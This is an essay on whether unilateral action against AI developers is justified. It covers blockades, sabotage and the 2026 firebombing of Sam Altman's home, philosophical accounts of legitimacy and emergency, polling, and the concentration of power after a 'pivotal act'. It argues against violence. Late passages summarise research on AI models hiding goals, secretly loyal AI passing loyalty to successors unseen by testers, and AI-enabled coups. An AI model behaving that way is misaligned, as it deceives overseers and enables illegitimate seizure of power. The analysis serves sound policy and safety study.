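In 2026 a jury convicted one of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, of four misdemeanours. Kaufmyn, 68, had taught computer science for decades. Her lawyer said the judge dismissed one of the four on free-speech grounds, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She was sentenced to 14 days in jail and expected to serve seven. Kaufmyn said the group would now concentrate on City Hall, because legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

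Reichstadter credits the blockades with drawing worldwide attention and with a subpoena that would have made Altman testify. A court later quashed the subpoena. On the morning of the trial, about 20 members held a press conference that only one news outlet attended (Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026)). Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which broke no law, drew far more attention.

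### When is breaking the law defensible?

The philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives the standard account of civil disobedience, describing it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of the law that aims to change laws or policies. The protesters act openly and accept punishment, which shows that they respect the law in general. They appeal to the majority's sense of justice and leave the decision to the majority. Rawls adds that the injustice should be serious and clear, and that the protesters should normally have tried legal means first. He also thought that when several groups have equally good reasons to disobey, they may need to coordinate, because all of them acting at once could damage a legal order worth keeping.

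Stop AI's blockade closely fits Rawls's description of civil disobedience. The members announced their actions through a bullhorn, hurt nobody, admitted the facts in advance and went to court partly to spread their message. The blockade fits his conditions for justified disobedience less well. Extinction from AI is a disputed forecast, and a voter who thinks the technology is safe will see no injustice in building it. Reichstadter's question to Amodei is a better appeal to justice, because even someone who puts the risk at 1% can object to a company imposing it on people who never agreed. Protesters would also find it harder to say that they had exhausted legal means now than at the time of the blockade, five months after California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm. Since then the state has passed SB 53 and both houses of Congress have changed hands.

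Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to use the necessity defence, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. In California the defendant must have faced an emergency, had no adequate legal alternative, created no greater danger than the one avoided, and reasonably believed that the act was necessary. Chaining the doors of an empty office could not have prevented an extinction. The blockade makes more sense as a way of getting people to listen, and on that view the small harm it did to OpenAI was easily proportionate. The prosecution could argue that the protesters could have sought attention from the sidewalk instead, and Kaufmyn could answer that almost nobody notices people there.

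The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that Rawls's requirements are too narrow. She thinks covert, evasive or offensive lawbreaking can also be right, even in a fairly democratic society, as long as it respects other people's basic interests, including their lives and bodily safety. Anonymous leaking is one example. An employee who anonymously leaked proof that a company had lost control of a model would not meet Rawls's requirement of publicity, but might do much more good than a blockade. The leak would also give other people information they could use to decide for themselves.

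### Why sabotage works even less well against AI

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, goes further in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that decades of peaceful protest have failed to cut emissions and that climate activists should start destroying the machines that cause them, but never attack people. His reasoning is much like the argument from civilizational inadequacy. He also points out that popular histories of nonviolence tend to leave out the British suffragettes' arson and the African National Congress's sabotage campaign.

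Even someone who accepts sabotage against oil pipelines should hesitate to accept it against AI developers. Emissions add up, so shutting a pipeline for a year may prevent a year's worth of harm. The danger from superintelligence comes from whoever builds it first. If saboteurs set the leading developer back by six months and the runner-up is two months behind, the first superintelligence arrives only two months later, and a different, possibly less careful, company builds it. The sabotaged company would rebuild with more guards and more secrecy, so outsiders would know less about its work. Attacking a data centre could also endanger its staff and disrupt services that other people need. Sabotage is unjustified because it has too little prospect of success, regardless of how much property destruction would be proportionate.

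### Does an extreme wing help the moderates?

Malm's strongest practical argument is that a movement's extreme wing often helps it indirectly, by increasing support for its moderate wing. He thinks this happens because governments prefer to deal with the moderates. This is called a positive radical flank effect.

In 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate, with 2,772 people. All participants read about the same moderate group, but the description of a second group varied. When the second group used tactics such as destroying property, participants saw the moderate group as less radical, identified with it more and supported it more. A radical agenda without radical tactics did not have this effect. Markus Ostarek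 and colleagues reported a similar pattern in 2024. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for a week, and support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The rise was small, and the survey had no comparison group that had missed the protests.

Support for a whole movement, however, tends to fall when its tactics are more extreme. In six experiments published in 2020, Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff had people read about protesters who did things like block highways or vandalise property. Participants supported movements with more extreme tactics less, and in five of the six experiments they also supported the underlying cause less. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza were already running a survey when street violence broke out in Barcelona. Support for 15-M, a Spanish anti-austerity movement, was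 about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the violence than among those interviewed before it.

These results are compatible because a moderate group can gain from the contrast while the cause as a whole loses. The gain depends on whether the public can tell the groups apart. Participants in the experiments could do this easily because they read a separate description of each group. It may be harder in the AI movement, where two of the groups have names as similar as PauseAI and Stop AI. After the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, both had to explain that the suspect was not a member.

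A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* claimed that nonviolent movements achieve their goals more often than violent ones. The best-known evidence is Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), a study of 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%.

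Critics object that people may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, which would make violence look less effective than it is. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that many campaigns counted as nonviolent included riots or fighting without firearms, and that these campaigns did at least as well as the strictly peaceful ones. Chenoweth has also found that success rates have fallen. Between 2010 and 2020, fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions and about 8% of violent ones succeeded.

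The comparison is weaker evidence for small protest groups, because Chenoweth and Stephan attribute most of the nonviolent campaigns' advantage to their size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, compared with about 50,000 for the average violent one. A blockade by a handful of people doesn't have that advantage. These campaigns also weren't trying to stop a technology that several countries are developing at once.

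Attacks by small groups have a worse record than mass uprisings. In 2006, Max Abrahms studied 28 groups that the US government had designated as terrorist organisations and found that they had achieved 7% of their 42 policy goals. Groups that mostly attacked civilians consistently failed. The list may overrepresent failures, because groups that win tend to come off it, but even a success rate several times higher would be poor.

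### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Before dawn on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outer gate and injured nobody. Police soon arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the federal complaint alleges that he had travelled to the city to kill Altman. It also alleges that he hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

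According to the complaint, officers found the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman with a document that called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors. It discussed "our impending extinction", and its author wrote that anyone who urged others to kill had to lead by example (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*).

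Moreno-Gama faces two federal charges and eight state ones, including two counts of attempted murder (Courthouse News, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*). On May 5 he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Associated Press, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June police were trying to identify a woman they thought might have helped him (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). On July 8 the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. Ward said her client had acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI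 CEO's SF home*).

The San Francisco district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, had earlier said there was no evidence of mental health problems and that she saw "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". The disagreement affects both the verdict and what can be learned from the case about the argument about extinction. If Jenkins is right and the allegations are true, someone followed that argument to a murderous conclusion. If Ward is right, the case is much weaker evidence of where the argument leads people who are well.

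Groups that warn about extinction condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day (Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026)). PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". It said the suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said that it was deeply committed to nonviolence, and that the suspect had once asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

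In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, Stop AI's co-founder, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said that he had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon. He had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He has since disappeared and no longer belongs to the group. His alleged threats show that even a founder's commitment to nonviolence can break down, though not that blockades lead to violence.

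### Do warnings of extinction invite violence?

After the attack, some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026)). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed these groups, made the most careful version of this argument. She told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence, but that when people such as Yudkowsky keep insisting extinction is imminent, young, anxious followers can become radicalised without anyone telling them to attack.

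This is partly right, since the ordinary reasons against hurting people can start to look small if everyone is about to die. But the belief that institutions will fail probably does more harm than the belief that extinction is near. A person who fears extinction has plenty to do if they think a treaty is possible, but few options that aren't desperate once they have given up on institutions. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, defended its protests by saying that they "give people something other than violence to do".

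The charge would also apply to many people whom Weiss-Blatt's argument does not mention. Amodei signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". A few days of bad headlines are not evidence that either was wrong. Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", but asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks that ignoring the groups that want regulation can itself breed resentment.

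Very few people who have heard these warnings have hurt anybody, so the warnings alone rarely cause violence, though they may have contributed in a rare case. It seems fair to ask those who give the warnings to both condemn violence and explain why it would not help. Several have done both, including Mowshowitz, who called violence immoral and ineffective in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* and said it would be immoral even if it were effective.

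### Why airstrikes but not firebombs?

Yudkowsky has had to answer a sharper form of the charge because he has publicly called for the use of force. His March 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, called for states to track all advanced AI chips and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He accepted that enforcement might carry some risk of nuclear war. Yudkowsky and Soares kept this position in their 2025 book, which proposed that states first warn a country building such a data centre and attack the data centre only if the warnings failed.

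In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that a treaty needs force behind it, but he argues that the force behind a law is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A government that knows the limit on chips can stay below it, and if everyone does so, no force is used. An executive cannot protect himself from private attackers in this way, because each may set a different limit and none can promise that the others will stop.

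Yudkowsky also makes a practical argument. According to Askwho Casts AI's summary for an audio version of the essay, shutting down a single company, researcher or national data centre does not change the overall course. His proposed treaty would restrain every developer at once by gathering the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

The distinction between enforcing a treaty and acting unilaterally is not always clear. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the airstrikes described in the TIME essay would hit countries outside the agreement, so they would not be treaty enforcement. Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and a country does not lose that protection because others have signed a treaty. Such a strike would still be predictable and avoidable,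 unlike a firebomb. But the people bombed would not have consented to the rule, and they could object much as critics do to a pivotal act.

Several readers pressed Yudkowsky on what follows if institutions do fail and there is never a treaty to enforce. Waiting for lawful force would then be pointless, which removes part of the reason for restraint, but the practical part gets stronger. A government that won't restrain AI companies will still protect them from arsonists. People who wanted to stop AI by violence would have to defeat the police and armies of every country developing it, and anyone able to do that could have passed a law instead.

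The formula for comparing unilateral action with reliance on institutions leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that institutions have only a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and that an attack lowers this to 4% by discrediting everyone who wants reform. To break even, the attack would need a chance of just over 1% of stopping dangerous AI permanently and everywhere. Killing one executive or burning one building is far less likely than that to succeed, because the company would appoint a successor and its rivals would carry on.

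Somebody who is certain that institutions will fail would still accept any chance of success above zero, so the argument also depends on its last premise, that nothing else forbids the attempt. Most accounts of self-defence allow killing only when it would avert a threat and nothing less would. Even if building dangerous AI made an executive a legitimate target in principle, which is far from obvious, killing him would not avert the threat. A fire at his house could also kill his family, who threaten nobody. Whether a great enough emergency can suspend such limits is a question about who has the right to decide for everyone.

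The unilateralist's curse is also most severe here, because anyone can attempt an attack, while perhaps half a dozen groups might be able to attempt a pivotal act. If 100,000 people believed that AI was about to kill everyone, and each had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly concluding that violence would help, the chance that at least one of them would reach that conclusion is about 63%. Asking each person to weigh the case carefully doesn't solve this, but a flat rule against violence does, because people who follow it don't judge the case for themselves. The rule would have a downside if a private person could carry out an attack that stopped AI development worldwide, but nobody has described such an attack.

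## Who has the right to decide for everyone?

People who object to a group acting alone often make three complaints at once: the group may be wrong about the danger, its attempt may do harm, and it has no right to decide for everyone. The philosopher David Estlund sums up the third in *Democratic Authority* (2008) as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Suppose that a company's AI shuts down every rival project overnight. The company was right about the danger, its action hurts nobody, and humanity survives because of it. Billions of people could still object that the company never asked them.

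### What could give a group the right?

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), John Locke argues that people are naturally free and equal, so political power over anyone requires that person's consent. Requiring everyone's agreement for every act that affects everyone would rule out pivotal acts, but it would also rule out treaties and decisions to let AI companies carry on. Locke avoids this problem by requiring unanimity only to form a political community, which then decides by majority.

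A doctor may presume an unconscious patient's consent to treatment only because the patient can't answer. A group that keeps its plan secret might similarly say that people would agree to be saved if they understood the danger, but the public can answer and the group has chosen not to ask.

Democratic procedure is a second possible source of the right. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that people disagree about how to live together and tend to favour their own interests without noticing. Giving everyone an equal say treats them as equals despite these disagreements and biases, while a group that decides alone treats its own judgement as worth more than everyone else's. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies a similar principle to systems that influence loans and university admissions, arguing that the people they affect should have a say. This argument is stronger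 when the technology might kill the people it affects.

A group that won a vote would no longer be acting alone, but there is no world electorate. An American vote would include about 4% of humanity. An elected government that built superintelligence would therefore have a better claim to decide than a company would, but it would still be deciding for billions of people in other countries.

If there is no time for a vote, a group could act first and answer for it later. Locke's *Second Treatise* describes legislative power as a trust that the people can take back if the legislature betrays them. Answering afterwards suits emergencies better than prior consent does, but it works only if people survive the group's mistakes and can still punish the group. A pivotal act might kill everyone who could judge it if it failed, or leave the group too powerful for any court to punish if it succeeded.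 Someone who cut the power to one data centre and waited for the police could be held to account much more easily.

The last possible basis for a right to decide is good results. Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first than by relying on their own judgement. Everyone has reason to avoid being killed by AI, so if a group really knew which projects would kill everyone, its instruction to stop them might have some authority.

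This theory is the most favourable to a small group, but it offers only narrow authority. Knowing which AI projects are dangerous doesn't make someone an expert on how people should live afterwards. The group would also need to show that its judgement was better, and it could have no record of preventing extinctions to cite as evidence. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) accepts that good outcomes contribute to legitimacy, but only alongside informed consent and a system in which people share control equally.

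### Can an emergency replace permission?

All of this may seem irrelevant in an emergency. Locke himself thought that rulers sometimes need prerogative, a power "to act according to discretion, for the public good", without the law's authority and even against it. He reasoned that legislatures can be slow and that no law can foresee every accident. His example is a law against pulling down an innocent man's house, which would do harm if the house next door were burning and the fire would otherwise spread.

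The California Supreme Court decided such a case in 1853. During a fire in San Francisco in 1849, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, had ordered men to blow up a house while its owner, Surocco, was still removing his goods. Surocco sued for what he could have saved. The court ruled that Geary owed him nothing, because destroying the house was necessary and it would have burned anyway. Supporters of a pivotal act could say the same about rival AI projects, since their owners would lose everything anyway if humanity went extinct.

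However, everyone in San Francisco could see the fire. In 1997, the International Court of Justice considered a more disputed danger. Hungary had abandoned its part of a dam project on the Danube and pleaded ecological necessity. The court accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but it found the dangers Hungary described too uncertain. It added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway, because Hungary had helped bring the situation about. The ruling concerns states, but the same principle would count against an AI company that helped start a race and then cited the race as its reason for breaking the rules.

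Locke's conditions are also hard for a private group to satisfy. Prerogative belongs to an executive whom the people have trusted with power, and it lasts only until the legislature can conveniently meet. The US Congress has been meeting throughout the AI race. It has failed to pass strong laws, but Locke's argument applies more easily to a legislature that cannot act in time than to one that has chosen not to act. He allows that a private person who breaks the law may deserve "reward and pardon", but he leaves the decision to pardon to someone else.

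Locke adds that good rulers can endanger liberty, because their successors cite what they did as a precedent. He says there may be no judge on earth to decide whether a ruler has used prerogative well, and that people who believe a ruler is destroying them may "appeal to heaven", by which he means resist. Anyone claiming prerogative over the whole world would have to expect resistance too, including from states with nuclear weapons.

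Necessity also justifies less than a pivotal act requires. Geary could destroy one house, but that gave him no say over what Surocco built next. Necessity at most requires other people to forgive an act, but a group that wanted to end the acute risk period would need them to obey it, because it would have to stop new projects for years.

### Would extinction risk count as a supreme emergency?

The philosopher Michael Walzer offers a more radical exception in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He holds that armies must not deliberately attack civilians, but that a community may break even this rule in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". He thought, with some hesitation, that Britain met both conditions when it began bombing German cities, while a Nazi victory seemed close, but not when it continued after that danger had passed. He also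 holds that leaders who are right to break the rule are still guilty of what they did.

Extinction easily meets the condition of gravity, and Walzer names the destruction of humanity as the one loss greater than the end of a community. Imminence is much harder to establish. People in Britain in 1940 knew Germany was dangerous because it had already conquered France, whereas the case that AI will soon cause extinction depends on forecasts. The AI Futures Project expects AI to match the best human researchers soon, but many people who accept that forecast of ability don't expect extinction to follow. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which just over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That share is alarming, but most of the researchers did not agree.

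A supporter can reply that a modest probability is enough when the stakes are this high. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. And if a superintelligence would hide its intentions until it could win, experts might not agree until it is too late.

This is a good reason for governments to act before they are certain, but a worse one for letting any group suspend the rules, because even a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and many groups could claim to have found a danger of that size. Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) defends Walzer's exception partly because its limits are so tight. The danger must be imminent, which keeps the exception from becoming a permanent licence, since people who still have time can try ordinary methods first. A sensible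 version of this requirement for AI would be that waiting any longer would lose the last chance to prevent the disaster. That is difficult to claim a month before a new Congress takes office, unless one accepts the shortest forecasts.

Another difficulty is who may declare the emergency. In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Jeremy Waldron considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that a country's enemies could use it too. If it does, an American company that invoked it against its rivals would have to accept that China could invoke it against the company. Stephen Nathanson objects that Walzer condemns terrorism while allowing states to attack civilians in an emergency. One way to defend Walzer is to say that only a community's leaders may use the exception, which would rule out a private laboratory. Without that restriction, individuals could also use it to justify attacks such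 as firebombings.

### Don't AI companies already decide for everyone?

People who favour acting alone have a strong reply. If a group holds back, the decision falls to a few AI companies, which didn't ask humanity either. Hubinger, who works for one of them, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says, "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

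Somebody who asks a chatbot to improve a letter hasn't agreed to a risk of extinction, and a legislature that has never voted on superintelligence hasn't authorised it, so the companies don't have public consent merely because their work is legal and more than a billion people choose to use AI. Legality gives the companies one advantage over a secret group, because lawmakers can change the rules the companies work under, but that advantage shrinks if the companies hide what their models can do.

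*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines a related defence of Anthropic, which publishes the principles it wants its AI to follow. The defence is that someone has to decide, and Anthropic at least does so thoughtfully. The paper replies that publishing a document "does not make its authors accountable to those it governs". It traces the problem to a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to settle such principles. It adds that Anthropic knows the public can contribute, since its own researchers have tried it. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for how one of its models should behave, but they had no say in whether the company should build more powerful ones.

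So the companies lack permission too, but that alone doesn't give anyone else permission. If one factory pollutes a river illegally, a second factory doesn't gain the right to pollute it, even if its waste is cleaner. A laboratory that builds superintelligence because its rivals are doing so without consent is like the second factory. It may still have a good argument based on results, but its rivals' wrongdoing doesn't add to its authority.

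*Stopping* the first factory is different. A passer-by who sees a man about to fire into a crowd may grab his arm without asking anyone's permission, because shooting would violate the crowd's right not to be shot at. Preventing a danger therefore needs less authority than creating one. But the passer-by may use only as much force as necessary and may not put the crowd in similar danger.

A pivotal act carried out by a superintelligence does not meet that last condition. Suppose a rival's project has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a group can prevent this only by using an AI that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. Using the AI would make people safer, but the group would still be imposing a 10% risk of death on all of them, and it would need the permission its rival lacked. Cutting the power to the rival's data centres would impose no such risk, so a shutdown without powerful AI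 is easier to justify in principle.

Stopping AI also denies its possible benefits to people who want them. Somebody with an incurable disease might gladly accept a 5% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure. A permanent ban would overrule that person, just as building superintelligence overrules everyone who refuses the risk. A temporary halt lets both sides argue their case later, so it needs less authority than either a permanent ban or building superintelligence.

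Governments are better placed than private groups to stop a reckless AI company. If Druzin and colleagues are right that states have a legal duty to act, a government that lets such a company continue is itself doing wrong. But that duty belongs to an institution that can make binding law and that voters or courts can correct. A private group doesn't gain that authority or accountability when a government neglects its duty.

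### What does the public want?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people have since signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, even a superintelligence that scientists had proved safe would need the public's support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told Hardin that the Statement simply asks for adequate safety measures, but that describes only the first condition. The Statement doesn't specify how much support counts as strong, or which public has to give it. It also requires public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it, in line with the view that preventing a danger needs less authority than allowing one.

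Alongside the Statement, the institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted between September 29 and October 5. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that supporters expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. After reading this, 64% said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, with 30% choosing never. Another 16% wanted development to continue through normal business or as fast as possible. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% chose "as quickly as possible", and that 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced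 AI until it is proven safe.

The institute's president, Max Tegmark, used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", according to Hardin. This overstates the result, because the 95% includes people who were unsure or were content with ordinary commercial development.

Opposition was higher among people who knew more about what AI can do. Of those who scored well on a test of AI's current abilities, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was safe or never built, compared with 49% of those who scored badly. This counts against the idea that the public is simply ignorant, though respondents got credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so the test may partly have measured alarm. By contrast, 52% of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development. If that is typical, the people best placed to build superintelligence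 are unusually willing to accept the risk for everyone else.

Other surveys find similar caution. In October 2025, Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults to choose between more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress" and faster progress with less oversight. They preferred oversight by 54% to 23% (*AI Safety Toplines*, 2025). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters a year later, in which 58% opposed companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" and 61% thought humans would have little or no control over it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll from the same month of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly.

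These results are strong evidence against the claim that Americans have silently agreed to a race. They are much weaker evidence that Americans have given anyone a mandate to stop it, partly because the answers depend on the question. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported broad support for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence. Eight days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. These findings can both be true if people want to ban superintelligence and only slow ordinary AI, but a government would need to know which they meant. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the three most popular policies included both regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software, although medicines need approval before sale and most software doesn't.

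People who agree on caution still disagree about who should oversee AI. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters favoured a careful approach. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In Labow's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Trust can also change quickly with events. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026 the two parties' figures had almost exactly swapped, though majorities of both still wanted strict regulation.

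In an election, unlike a poll, candidates have to defend their plans, and voters know that the result will bind them and that they can remove the winner later. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should wait hasn't chosen a person to enforce this, or agreed to sabotage, a risk of war, or the use of one company's AI to shut down the others. American polls also don't measure what people in India or Nigeria would accept. The best use of these surveys is to press legislators to hold a vote on the issue, which nobody has done yet.

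## What would happen to the power such a group gained?

A group whose pivotal act succeeded would have the most powerful AI in the world. Even if it only wanted to prevent extinction, its success would also concentrate power, giving the group control over other people that they could not check or reverse.

The act itself requires this power, so careful planning can't remove the problem. A group that can shut down every AI project, including those that governments own and soldiers guard, can also shut down a newspaper, a court or an army. It has to watch the world's data centres to notice when somebody starts again. It also has to keep these abilities until the acute risk period is over, because the danger would return if it gave them up sooner. The group itself would judge when that period was over.

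The longer the danger lasts, the more chances there are for abuse. If the chance that somebody misuses the power is 5% a year, the chance that it happens at least once is about 40% over ten years and 79% over thirty. That person could be a founder, a successor, or a hacker who gets into the system.

A narrower tool, such as a device that could only switch off AI chips, would be safer because it would be little use for running a country. But Yudkowsky, in arguing for a pivotal act, says that nothing so limited would be enough, so anyone who accepts his argument also has to accept that the group will end up with far more general power.

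### What used to limit rulers

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the limit that such refusals place on people seeking power. They mostly discuss how a few people might take over one country, and think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do so.

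Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems did those jobs, they could all obey one person, which would make strikes and civil disobedience much less effective. Daniel Kokotajlo told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans".

AI systems might also be secretly loyal to somebody. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. If a secretly loyal model helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and outside testers might be too far behind the company's technology to notice.

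A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves, perhaps on grounds of security. In a fictional example in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the head of a national project in 2030 replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he makes every later system loyal to himself, including those the army uses. He starts with roughly the same motive as someone planning a pivotal act. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, suggests that Anthropic's Mythos model has already made some kinds of coup more plausible, because fewer people would need to cooperate to cause serious disruption.

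Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, let independent teams test for hidden loyalties, and give several outside bodies access to the strongest models. They want governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to seize power. They admit that a leader might remove many of these safeguards while taking control, but they hope that powerful people will agree to restrain one another because they don't know who would win.

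One reader argued, more cynically, that a leader who fears a coup by the other side may respond by putting allies in charge of the AI companies, which would make a coup by the leader's own side easier. The reply was that any one person's chance of winning is tiny, so cooperating to prevent a coup is the better strategy. That is true for most people, but less so for someone who already runs the leading project.

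A group planning a pivotal act would find it hard to adopt these safeguards. Outside testers might discover the plan and report it. An AI successfully trained to refuse to help a few people override governments would also refuse to carry out the act.

### Russell, Baruch and the American bomb

The group could promise to give its power back. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) says that the first project to build AGI might gain enough of an advantage to become a world government without intending to. It could return power to others, for example by giving elected leaders a copy of the AI, but that would be "the project's choice".

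The closest precedent is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1949. The philosopher Bertrand Russell began *The Atomic Bomb* (1945) three days after the destruction of Hiroshima. He wanted an international authority with the sole right to make such bombs and enough armed force to protect them, but he expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. He therefore considered a less desirable plan, in which the United States would use its temporary advantage to insist that every country disarm unless it joined a close American alliance. If this took one or two wars, he thought they would be short. He feared that "respect for international justice" would stop Washington from trying it.

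Historians still argue about whether Russell was recommending a preventive war. According to Perkins (1994), he thought the West should fight the Soviets unless they accepted international controls under the threat of war. David Blitz agrees in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell wanted the threat to prevent a war rather than start one. But a threat works only if the other side believes it, and Russell wrote in October 1945 that a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find". Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, going ahead without it while leaving it free to join later. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), he complained that America's refusal to renounce using the bomb had made an agreement on international control less likely.

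The United States did offer to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed that a United Nations authority should own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, from the uranium mines onwards. No country could veto the punishment of cheats. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while it waited for the Americans to keep their promise. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

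A group that had carried out a pivotal act would have the same difficulty getting anyone to believe its promise. It would say it must keep control until the danger had passed, and everyone else would have to trust its judgement about when that was. Rendall and colleagues expect proposals for an international AI monopoly to face some of the obstacles that stopped Baruch's plan. The group might not need anyone's agreement, though, if its AI was strong enough.

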